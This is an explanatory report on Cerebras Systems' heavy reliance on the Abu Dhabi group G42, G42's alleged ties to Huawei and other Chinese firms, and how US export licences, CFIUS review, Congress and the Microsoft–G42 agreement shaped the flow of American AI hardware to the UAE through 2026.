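# Cerebras Systems, G42's China ties and US national security scrutiny

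## What did Cerebras sell to G42, and how could Washington intervene?

Cerebras Systems is a California company that designs very large computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 and the first half of 2024, it earned more than four-fifths of its revenue from G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 also held Cerebras stock and had agreed to buy much more. American officials and members of Congress distrusted G42 because of its dealings with Huawei and other Chinese firms, and feared that China might get access to American AI hardware through it. When Cerebras tried to go public in 2024, it had to describe its relationship with G42 in detail.

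### The two companies

Chipmakers normally print many chips on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras, founded in 2016, makes one processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine, from the whole wafer to reduce the movement of data between chips. An AI model constantly moves numbers between memory and processing cores. When engineers spread the work over hundreds of ordinary graphics processors (GPUs, the kind Nvidia sells), moving data from chip to chip takes a good deal of time and power. On one giant chip, most of that movement stays on the silicon. In the draft prospectus it submitted confidentially to the US stock market regulator on 29 August 2024, Cerebras (2024) said its third-generation engine had 900,000 cores and was 57 times the size of the leading GPU.

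Cerebras sells its chip only as part of a complete system with its own power supply and cooling (the CS-2, first shipped in 2021, and the CS-3 of 2024), and links these systems into supercomputers. The design allows up to 2,048 systems to be linked. The largest cluster had a little over 100 in late September 2024, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*. Customers can install the machines in their own data centres or rent time on them over a network (cloud computing).

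G42 (Group 42 Holding Ltd), founded in 2018, sells AI, cloud computing and data analysis to governments and large companies. A sale to G42 was an ordinary commercial sale, except that its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family and the UAE's national security adviser. G42's chief executive is Peng Xiao. Its subsidiaries include Core42 in cloud services, Khazna in data centres, M42 in health care and Presight in analytics. G42 told Cerebras that its owners in mid-2024 included Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, the Abu Dhabi government investment fund Mubadala, and a vehicle of the Royal Group, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs.

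### The trade up to mid-2024

The partnership began with a memorandum of understanding that Cerebras (2021) announced in November 2021. Under it, G42 would upgrade its own cloud with CS-2 systems installed in the Gulf. That month a G42 affiliate paid about $40 million for roughly 1% of Cerebras.

G42 first placed large orders with Cerebras in 2023. It rented cloud time in the second quarter. In the third, it signed a framework agreement and a multi-year contract for data centre space and operation, and ordered a cluster of 64 CS systems. It ordered two more clusters before the end of the year. The two companies were building Condor Galaxy, a planned network of nine linked supercomputers. UAE Perspectives' *Cerebras* (2026), a page promoting Emirati business, values the network at $900 million.

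Published figures for the size of these machines conflict, and the 64 systems in Cerebras's filing are the safer number. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* lists 576 engines, 489 million cores and a price of around $900 million for the first Condor Galaxy machine alone. Those figures probably describe the whole network, since 576 is nine times 64 and the price matches the total for all nine machines. Tom's Hardware's *China could have access to the largest AI chips ever made* refers to a supercomputer with 54 million cores, which is about 64 engines at The Next Platform's ratio of cores to engines.

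G42's commitments to Cerebras grew quickly in 2024. In April, G42 agreed to order at least $300 million of equipment and services, and it paid the $300 million in advance in May. If G42 did not place the orders, Cerebras would have to return whatever it had not yet paid to suppliers, and G42 would take over the rights to the inventory bought with the rest. Another agreement in May committed G42 to about $1.43 billion of purchases, directly or through a third party, with the full amount due in advance before 28 February 2025. In return, Cerebras made pricing commitments to G42 through the end of 2025. In July, G42 placed an order for $178.7 million, which counted toward the $1.43 billion. The Next Platform ties both agreements to the Condor Galaxy build-out.

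Also in May 2024, G42 agreed to buy about 22.9 million new Cerebras shares for $335 million, subject to regulatory approval. The price was $14.66 a share, little more than half what it had paid in 2021. Based on the share count at the end of 2023, the purchase would have raised G42's stake from about 1% to around a sixth, not counting employee options or any stock sold to other investors. G42 also obtained an option to buy more stock at 17.5% below market value if it placed very large further orders. Cerebras gave worked examples for orders of $500 million and $5 billion.

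| Period | Cerebras's total revenue | G42's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 83% |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | 87% |

Cerebras's revenue from customers other than G42 was about $13.6 million in 2023, less than its total revenue of $24.6 million in 2022. The $1.43 billion commitment was about 18 times its 2023 revenue. G42 also paid in advance, which reduced the working capital Cerebras had to find elsewhere. If the government had stopped G42 from buying, Cerebras would therefore have lost most of its revenue and a good part of its financing.

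### What the government could do

No American agency had to approve the relationship as a whole. The government's powers attach to particular acts, and different bodies hold them.

An export licence is permission to send a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, to a given country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides applications. The rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user within a foreign country. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence rule for advanced chips to Country Group D:4, a set of countries that includes the UAE. From then on, Cerebras needed permission to ship its systems to Abu Dhabi. BIS could refuse, delay its decision, or attach conditions that the buyer would not accept. It can also approve large sales. The Commerce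 Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* of November 2025 authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Under the 2023 rule, the licence requirement applies to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5, which includes China, even when they operate in other countries. The UAE is not in that group, so G42's Emirati ownership did not by itself create a licence requirement elsewhere. Whether G42 faced one depended on where a machine was sent.

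The Entity List targets buyers rather than destinations. It is a BIS list of foreign parties that can receive American goods only under a licence, which BIS often refuses. A committee of officials from Commerce and other departments adds a party when it has specific grounds to believe the party has acted, or may well act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. A listing can cover all goods subject to the export rules, including ordinary ones, so it would have hurt G42 far beyond its purchases of AI chips. But the list also applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. It would not in itself have barred Cerebras from installing a machine for G42 in an American data centre, although a supplier might well have hesitated to keep serving a customer that its own government had just listed.

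The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, reviews deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. It also reviews some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, where the investor would gain a board seat, a say in certain decisions or access to technical information that is not public. CFIUS can require conditions or refer a deal to the president, who alone may block it. Selling $335 million of stock to a foreign customer may trigger a review, but selling that customer a supercomputer does not. Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of the planned sale of voting shares, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*. The matter stayed open until March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

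Congress cannot use any of these powers in individual cases. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the body most active on G42, can investigate, question officials, publish its findings and recommend action. It cannot refuse a licence, put a company on the Entity List or stop a share sale. Congress can change the laws that govern BIS and CFIUS, but that takes both chambers and normally the president's signature. In a single case, its members rely on pressure, either by making approval politically risky for an agency or by alarming a company's investors.

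### Where the machines stood

Cerebras disclosed in its draft prospectus that it held a BIS licence to send CS-2 systems to G42 in the UAE. The company wrote that all the systems G42 had bought or ordered "have been or are expected to be deployed in the United States", where installation requires no export licence, so it had not needed the one it held. Cerebras (2024) announced the public version of the filing on 30 September, and its *Risk Factors* chapter repeats the statement unchanged.

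This is the company's own account, but it is specific, and companies face legal liability for false statements in a prospectus. It also fits what is known of G42's wider operations. Semafor's *G42's US compute 4x higher than in the UAE* reported in October 2024 that the group had four times as much computing power in the United States as in the UAE. The 2021 plan was to equip a cloud in the Gulf, but G42 ended up owning supercomputers in the United States.

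Keeping the systems in American data centres largely removes the risk of diversion, the passing of controlled hardware from an approved buyer to one who is not allowed to have it. Diversion usually happens after a lawful export, when a buyer abroad resells the licensed chips or moves them to another site, where American inspectors may have trouble tracking them. To divert a system from an American data centre, someone would have to remove it and ship it out of the country, and that shipment would need its own licence. The location also put G42's purchases outside the October 2023 rule. Of the powers described above, only CFIUS review clearly applied to the relationship as it stood in 2024, because it covered G42's stake in Cerebras regardless of where the computers were.

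That was true of the 2024 orders, but plans have since changed. By October 2025 Cerebras was aiming for 40 megawatts of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi itself, according to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion*. In its final prospectus of May 2026, Cerebras reported that it had licences to send CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 systems to G42 and to another Abu Dhabi customer, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The licences require Cerebras and its customers to take strict security measures against diversion and misuse, and BIS can revoke them if either party fails to do so.

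Keeping the machines in America does not prevent remote access, which means using AI chips over a network without physically holding them. A user in another country can open an account, upload data and code, train a model on the machine, and download the result. The export rules of 2024 generally treated this as a service rather than an export of the hardware, so a firm that could not lawfully have received a CS-2 might still have rented time on one. Tom's Hardware described the fear that China "could" gain such access through G42, and reported G42's denial that it had broken any regulations.

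The seriousness of this risk depended on who controlled the accounts. G42 owned the Condor Galaxy Cloud, through which Cerebras also sold computing time to other customers. The systems bought under the $1.43 billion agreement were to be housed in buildings leased by G42 or its affiliates, who would oversee their operation. Any third party that bought machines under the agreement would pay G42 or an affiliate to run them. But Cerebras agreed in July 2024 to operate and manage some of G42's systems itself, which would have put American staff close to the work. Cerebras also had controls meant to keep out users from countries under US embargo or sanctions. In trade law that phrase usually means places such as Iran and North Korea, so the controls would not necessarily turn away an ordinary Chinese company. An operator can cut off rented access, which for the government is an advantage over a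 diverted machine, but this does not recover a model that the user has already downloaded.

BIS had seen this gap, and in January 2024 it proposed that American cloud providers and their resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, and that some providers report to the Commerce Department when a foreigner trains a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. Cerebras's May 2026 prospectus still described this as a proposal. The company was also watching the Remote Access Security Act, a bill it thought might affect outside access to its computers. When G42 placed its orders in 2023 and 2024, it was largely up to G42 and Cerebras who could log in to G42's American machines.

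## What linked G42 to China, and what did Congress and G42 do about it?

G42 had a large say in who could use the machines it bought from Cerebras, so American officials had to decide how far they trusted G42. The evidence of G42's Chinese connections varies in strength. Company registers, press releases and G42's own statements establish most of the commercial ties. The Select Committee relied partly on documents it says it reviewed but did not reproduce. The most serious claims come from anonymous officials who described classified intelligence to newspapers.

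### Huawei and BGI

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, used to supply G42 with servers and other data centre equipment, according to *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023). American officials allege that Huawei has ties to China's military and that its equipment exposes customers to espionage, which Huawei denies. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, acknowledged to the New York Times in November 2023 that the company's "legacy technology supplier" had included Chinese hardware. He added that G42 had decided that year to upgrade a supercomputer with American suppliers, including Cerebras and Nvidia. Buying from Cerebras was therefore part of G42's move away from Chinese equipment.

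The Times article *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (Mazzetti and Wong, 2023) reported that American agencies, including the CIA, had concluded that Huawei and other Chinese companies helped build the infrastructure underlying G42's whole business. Huawei's equipment sales to G42 are on the public record, but this account of the extent of Chinese involvement relies on unnamed officials.

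G42's tie to BGI, a Chinese genomics group, dates from the Covid pandemic. In 2020 G42 announced a joint testing laboratory with BGI Genomics and helped distribute its tests. The UAE government donated tens of thousands of the tests to Nevada, but federal officials warned the state not to use them because they feared China might collect Americans' genetic data. In March 2023 the Commerce Department put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List, citing the risk that their work would assist Chinese government surveillance. Two unnamed officials also told Mazzetti and Wong of intelligence reports that G42's dealings could channel the genetic data of millions of Americans to Beijing, but they did not describe any transfer that had taken place.

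### Chinese holdings and Peng Xiao's earlier companies

G42 invested in China through 42XFund, a $10 billion fund with an office in Shanghai. The fund bought more than $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. It also invested in the industrial supplies arm of the online retailer JD.com.

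The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, traced other ties through corporate records. G42 had invested in HeyGears, a 3D printing firm in Guangzhou, and Jollychic, an online shop, in 2019. It had also opened two subsidiaries in China. Zhang Xiaoping, who ran both, had previously been chief operating officer of Yitu, an AI company that the US government sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly aiding the surveillance of China's Uyghur minority.

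Officials were also uneasy about G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. He studied in the United States, worked for the Virginia software company MicroStrategy until 2014, and later gave up his American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. In 2015 he took charge of Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter. That year Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary, with Xiao as executive director, and in 2017 it agreed with Huawei to develop "smart city" and public safety technology. The Wire China found these links in corporate data and company announcements.

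Xiao's companies also had a part in ToTok, a messaging app built with technology from a Chinese firm, Beijing Yeecall. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2019 that the Emirati government was using the app to spy on its users, which company representatives denied. This history is stronger evidence of Emirati surveillance than of any service to Beijing. The CIA compiled a classified profile of Xiao, but Mazzetti and Wong could not establish its conclusions.

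### The intelligence reports

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised G42 with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House in June 2023. According to a dozen people who knew of the talks, the administration wanted G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies and mentioned possible sanctions. CIA director William Burns and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also raised the matter in the Emirates that year. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told Mazzetti and Wong that he was surprised by these concerns and that no American official had raised them with his company.

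In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that American agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that China then used to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* relays two sources' claim that the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

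If the report is right, G42's technology has already strengthened China's armed forces, which is much more serious than owning ByteDance shares. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours tighter controls, called it unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025). Later accounts have also made the claim stronger. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, says G42 reportedly provided "U.S. technology", though neither Middle East Eye nor The Week described the software as American.

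### Gallagher's letter

On 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the Select Committee, wrote to Raimondo asking Commerce to investigate G42 as an export control risk (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). The committee released the letter six days later. Gallagher wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He cited, but did not quote, "documents reviewed by the Committee" for the claim that Xiao was affiliated with a large network of Emirati and Chinese companies that developed dual-use (civilian and military) technology and materially supported China's military. For much of the rest he cited press reports, including those of the Times and The Wire China, so the letter only partly corroborates those reports.

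In his letter, Gallagher named Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI as examples of American companies with extensive G42 relationships. He did not mention Cerebras, although he cited an article in which Mazzetti and Wong had described its supercomputer project with G42.

He also wanted BIS to examine research ties. In June 2023, G42 signed a partnership with Petuum, an American AI laboratory with roots in Carnegie Mellon University and early investment from the Chinese company Tencent. Petuum's founder, Eric Xing, and Xiao both held leadership positions at MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that later became a Cerebras customer. Gallagher wrote that MBZUAI had extensive relationships with Chinese universities subject to American export controls, and asked whether these connections were helping to move technology illegally.

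Gallagher also discussed Song-Chun Zhu in the letter. Zhu is a scientist who formerly directed a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Citing a magazine investigation, Gallagher wrote that Zhu had worked on Defense Department-funded research while taking part in the Thousand Talents plan, a Chinese state recruitment programme. Zhu left UCLA in 2020 and set up an AI institute in Beijing with China's science ministry. His connection to G42 was indirect. Gallagher pointed to Zhu's joint research with a G42 subsidiary, his collaboration with DarkMatter and his long acquaintance with Xing. The House Select Committee on the CCP asserted in its public summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), that Zhu "stole" millions of dollars of military-funded research. Gallagher did not use that word in the letter, and he cited no charge or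 court ruling against Zhu.

Gallagher ended the letter by asking Commerce to examine closely whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. If Commerce decided against listing any of them, he wanted a detailed explanation by 2 February.

| Companies Gallagher named | Connection to G42 |
|---|---|
| G42 Shanghai Investment; Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology | G42's subsidiaries in China |
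| Presight AI; Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence; Hayat Biotech | G42 businesses in data analysis, AI research and health care |
| Guangzhou HeyGears Technology | G42 investment; Xiao was vice chairman |
| Beijing Yeecall Interactive Network Technology | Supplied technology for ToTok |
| Pegasus Technology (Beijing) | Chinese arm of the company Xiao once ran |
| Five DarkMatter companies, in Guangzhou, Hong Kong, Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu | Gallagher called DarkMatter a corporate affiliate of G42 |

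G42 replied on 11 January with its *Statement on the New York Times article*, which "categorically" denied connections to the Chinese government and its military industry. The company acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese companies, which it called standard industry practice, and did not answer the findings one by one. It also said that since 2022 its strategy in advanced technology had been to align with American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies. Al Kaissi had told the Times that talks with Microsoft about replacing G42's infrastructure began in late 2022, which is consistent with that timing. The fund's purchase of ByteDance shares, reported in March 2023, is harder to reconcile with the strategy, unless a stake in TikTok's owner falls outside "advanced technology".

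Commerce appears never to have blacklisted G42. The Senate Banking Democrats, who had good reason to mention a listing, wrote only that G42 had been under evaluation for one. In November 2025, Commerce authorised G42 to buy advanced Nvidia chips. Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American* summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that said officials had discussed blacklisting the company but chose to try persuasion first.

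### Four different harms

Gallagher and the intelligence officials often grouped at least four dangers together when they spoke of technology "reaching China." A measure that prevents one of them may do nothing about another.

The most prominent concern in the letter was diversion. Gallagher warned that American hardware and software might pass to G42's affiliates in China. Neither he nor Mazzetti and Wong cited a case of an American AI chip reaching China through G42.

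Remote access was the more awkward problem for Cerebras, because the machines it had sold to G42 were already in America. Gallagher feared that Huawei might use advanced computing through the cloud services of partners such as G42, and that G42 might give BGI the computing power to analyse its genetic data.

Know-how can be passed on through files or by engineers. Gallagher's passages on Petuum and Zhu concern this risk, and two House committee chairmen asked for an intelligence assessment of it in a July 2024 letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). The alleged missile transfer would also be an example, since the sources spoke of software. Cerebras and G42 had developed an Arabic language model together, and such joint work spreads skills even when no hardware is transferred.

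Gallagher's letter did not raise CFIUS's concern, influence through ownership. Gulf money was already attracting attention, however. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) reports that in 2023 the Biden administration was reviewing more than half a dozen acquisitions, including deals by Mubadala, one of G42's owners. In the same article, Xiao called G42 "key investors in Cerebras", when G42 held about 1% of the company.

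### What G42 promised, and what outsiders could check

Xiao made the first public pledge in December 2023, about a month before Gallagher's letter, when he told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out hardware from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. He gave American pressure as the main reason, but also said Chinese companies were not leaders in AI.

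American officials seem to have checked at least part of this. According to the Journal, they gave Sheikh Tahnoon a list of demands in June 2023, including an independent audit of G42, and he agreed. The CIA later sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to assess the company. Xiao promised that Americans could visit its data centres and question its staff, and G42 removed $150 million worth of Huawei equipment. According to Nasha Niva, when intelligence contradicted Xiao's assurances, Gannon informally told him or Emirati officials, and the problems soon disappeared. G42 may have fixed them or learned to hide them better, and the public cannot tell which because neither Nasha Niva's summary nor The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* gives any audit findings. Some officials were satisfied. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s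 investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, publicly welcomed in June 2024 Microsoft's investment in G42 because it displaced Huawei.

The second pledge concerned G42's investments in China. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported in *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US* that 42XFund had disposed of its Chinese holdings. On 12 February Xiao told Bloomberg that G42 had sold all its investments in China and no longer needed a physical presence there.

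Gallagher had already welcomed the sale in a statement on 10 February. He said no company in China is truly private, so any investment there funds the Communist Party's military build-up, surveillance and human rights abuses (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*, 2024). That is a reason to stop money flowing into China, but selling ByteDance shares would do little to stop chips, computing time or research from going there, except by giving G42 fewer reasons to keep its Chinese partners happy.

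The sale was also a less complete financial break than it seemed. In July 2024, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes on AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported, citing unnamed people, that another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, had taken over management of 42XFund, including its stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Lunate belonged to International Holding Company, a conglomerate that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chaired. His Royal Group owned most of that conglomerate and was G42's parent. Xiao's statement may have been accurate for G42 itself, but the assets stayed within the sheikh's business empire.

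Outsiders cannot tell whether this broke a promise. G42 had reached a confidential agreement with the Biden administration in 2023 to turn away from China, but Bloomberg could not establish exactly what it had agreed to do with its Chinese assets. The fund's holdings were not public either. G42 referred questions to 42XFund, which did not respond, and Lunate declined to comment. A promise that binds only G42 also leaves the rest of the Emirati technology sector free to work with China. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, urged American officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing to make other companies turn away from China too.

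## On what terms may American AI hardware go to the Gulf?

Outsiders could check little of what G42 pledged in 2023 and early 2024. The Biden administration responded by bringing an American company into G42. On 15 April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* says the administration largely orchestrated the investment to shut China out. The investment built on G42's confidential 2023 agreement to turn away from China, which G42 had negotiated with BIS, according to Bloomberg's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024).

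### What Microsoft and G42 promised

The promises are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a contract between Microsoft and G42. The companies wrote it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments and gave assurances to both, but the two governments signed no accord of their own.

Most public information about the terms comes from the Times article and from Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), which drew on interviews with Microsoft executives. G42 had to stop using Huawei telecoms equipment. It could not use the technology it received for surveillance, and needed permission to share its own technology with other governments or armed forces. It also had to identify its customers and stop Chinese firms from training AI models on Microsoft's technology. Microsoft could audit G42's use and impose financial penalties, enforceable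 through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts, which would let it pursue G42's assets in many countries.

The companies did not publish the safeguards. In November 2025 Microsoft listed the subjects the agreement covers, including cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks, but did not explain how any of them works. Outsiders do not know how often Microsoft audits G42, what it has found, or how large the penalties are. The reported ban on Chinese firms concerns training, and it is unclear whether a Chinese firm could rent computing power to run a model it trained elsewhere. Microsoft also owns shares in G42 and sells to it, so it would lose money by punishing G42 severely.

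At first Microsoft kept the hardware, and G42 could use computing power in Microsoft's data centre in the UAE and resell services that ran on it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo stressed that the agreement did not authorise the transfer of AI models or GPUs. A later phase, which the companies had not yet negotiated, could include both chips and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so copying them in effect copies the model. Smith told Reuters that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with restricted physical access. Chips would need an export licence, but no regulation then restricted the export of models.

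### The chairmen's letter

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained to Reuters in May 2024 that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing on the deal. On 10 July he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as chairman of the Select Committee, wrote to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. In their letter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024), they asked for the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, to examine G42's ties to the Chinese state and the risk that hardware or research would reach China. They wanted to see the results before G42 received any technology, and to have a briefing before the administration approved the second phase, but they did not ask Sullivan to cancel the deal. The committee's press release, *McCaul, Moolenaar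 Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* (2024), called this a request for a "classified briefing".

The chairmen also wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls. They named none of these entities and cited no source. Their complaint about the process was stronger, because two private companies were deciding the safeguards for technology that the chairmen considered highly sensitive.

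Alper and Bing (2024) reported in *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal with Emirati AI* that Microsoft replied that it was working closely with the government and that national security would remain a "principal priority". A National Security Council spokesperson said the administration was in regular dialogue with lawmakers, which Sullivan looked forward to continuing. Neither reply promised the assessment or any other action. Microsoft later wrote that it had consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the agreement and had changed it in response. That may be true, but the chairmen were asking for the government's intelligence on G42, which Microsoft could not supply.

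### The 2025 agreement and the first licences for G42

Microsoft obtained licences from the Biden administration to send chips to its own data centres in the UAE, which allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there. Selling directly to G42 took longer.

The Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and restricted access to advanced chips for many of them, including the UAE. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, just before the president visited the Gulf. Exports of advanced chips to the UAE still needed a licence under the October 2023 requirement, which remained in force.

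During the visit the two governments announced a technology agreement. It included plans for the largest AI campus outside the United States, and the White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", according to The Cipher Brief. While the talks were still under way, Fortune (2025) reported from unnamed sources that the draft terms would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth reserved for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there.

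American officials spent months debating whether to sell chips directly to a company that Sheikh Tahnoon controlled, according to Middle East Eye's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft received licences in September 2025 for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. G42 received its own authorisation in November, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. Because the A100 is much older and weaker than the Blackwell, G42's allowance represented considerably more computing power than Microsoft's.

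Commerce attached security and reporting requirements to the November licences. It reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its promises to invest in the United States, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis on a national security law website. The approved quantity was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had sought, and only a "first batch" had arrived by July 2026.

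In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to build a system to track chips cryptographically and verify who was using them. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House hearing that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about access to G42's clusters in the UAE. The system would address remote access as well as diversion, which few earlier measures did. But it was only a plan, and Helberg described the arrangement as voluntary.

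### The rule of July 2026

BIS replaced most of this case-by-case licensing with a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register). The rule moved the UAE from Country Group D:4, which had brought the country under the chip controls in 2023, to A:5, which is mostly close American allies.

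On its own, that move would have let any Emirati company buy advanced chips freely, because BIS does not enforce the chip licence requirement for countries in A:5. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved entities.

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
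| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| G42 and Core42 | No | Approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Yes | May apply to BIS for approved status |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all the end users are approved. G42 could not, for example, order chips without a licence and hand them to an unapproved Emirati company. The general controls on dangerous end uses and blacklisted parties still apply. However, Eastland and King pointed out in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that the rule sets no limit on quantity. Eight months after its first licences, G42 could buy as many chips as suppliers would sell it.

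MGX is a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. The law firm Steptoe noted that BIS did not make MGX an approved entity, so the fund still has to apply for each licence. For now, the fund's advantage is a promise about how officials will treat those applications.

Companies not on the list can ask to join it. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS did not give the Defense Department a formal role in that decision.

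The approval allows G42 to possess the hardware, but it is less clear how it applies to customers who use the chips remotely. Just Security argued that the government had limited Chinese remote access through conditions in individual export licences, and that those limits disappear when no licence is needed. BIS attached no audit, reporting or cloud access conditions to G42's approval. The reported customer checks in G42's contract with Microsoft concern Microsoft's technology, so they may not cover chips that G42 can now buy directly from Nvidia. G42's own monitoring system is therefore the main known safeguard against remote misuse of those chips.

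Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, obtained authorisation for the same number of Blackwell chips as G42 in November 2025. The July 2026 rule did not extend to Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences. Just Security expected Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE.

### Would G42 become an American company?

Under the BIS rule, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approved status. BIS did not define the phrase, which could refer to where a firm is incorporated, where it has its head office, or who owns most of its shares. G42 could meet one of these tests without meeting the others. Emirati officials said that G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post.

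On 4 September 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* summarises the report. The options included an American majority shareholder or a new American entity, and G42 had made no final decision. The company said it does not comment on confidential discussions. G42 appears not to have announced a sale or a new American entity by early December 2026, four months before the deadline.

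TNW probably overstated the appeal of American ownership when it argued that this is the only arrangement G42 would not have to renew. The eight American companies are exempt because BIS listed them by name, and other American AI companies in the UAE must apply like anyone else. BIS can also amend the list. G42's approval expires automatically unless BIS acts, so a change of owner may not be enough without a new notice.

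American ownership could still give the US government more oversight of G42's operations, as Just Security acknowledged, but how much more would depend on details that nobody has published. Microsoft and Silver Lake already own minority stakes. Owning a majority of the shares would not necessarily bring a majority of the votes, and Sheikh Tahnoon might remain chairman.

### The case for selling

Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations have argued that the UAE is going to build AI data centres, and that if it builds them with American equipment, Washington gains influence and Huawei loses a customer. CSIS described the Biden administration's version as an offer of computing power with conditions attached, on the assumption that foreign governments would accept considerable inconvenience to get the best technology. "You cannot be both in China's camp and our camp," Raimondo told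 the Times. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that supplying allies would strengthen America's technological lead, according to BeInCrypto's account of a Times investigation. Microsoft and Nvidia had lobbied against the Biden rules, arguing that these would push allies towards Chinese suppliers.

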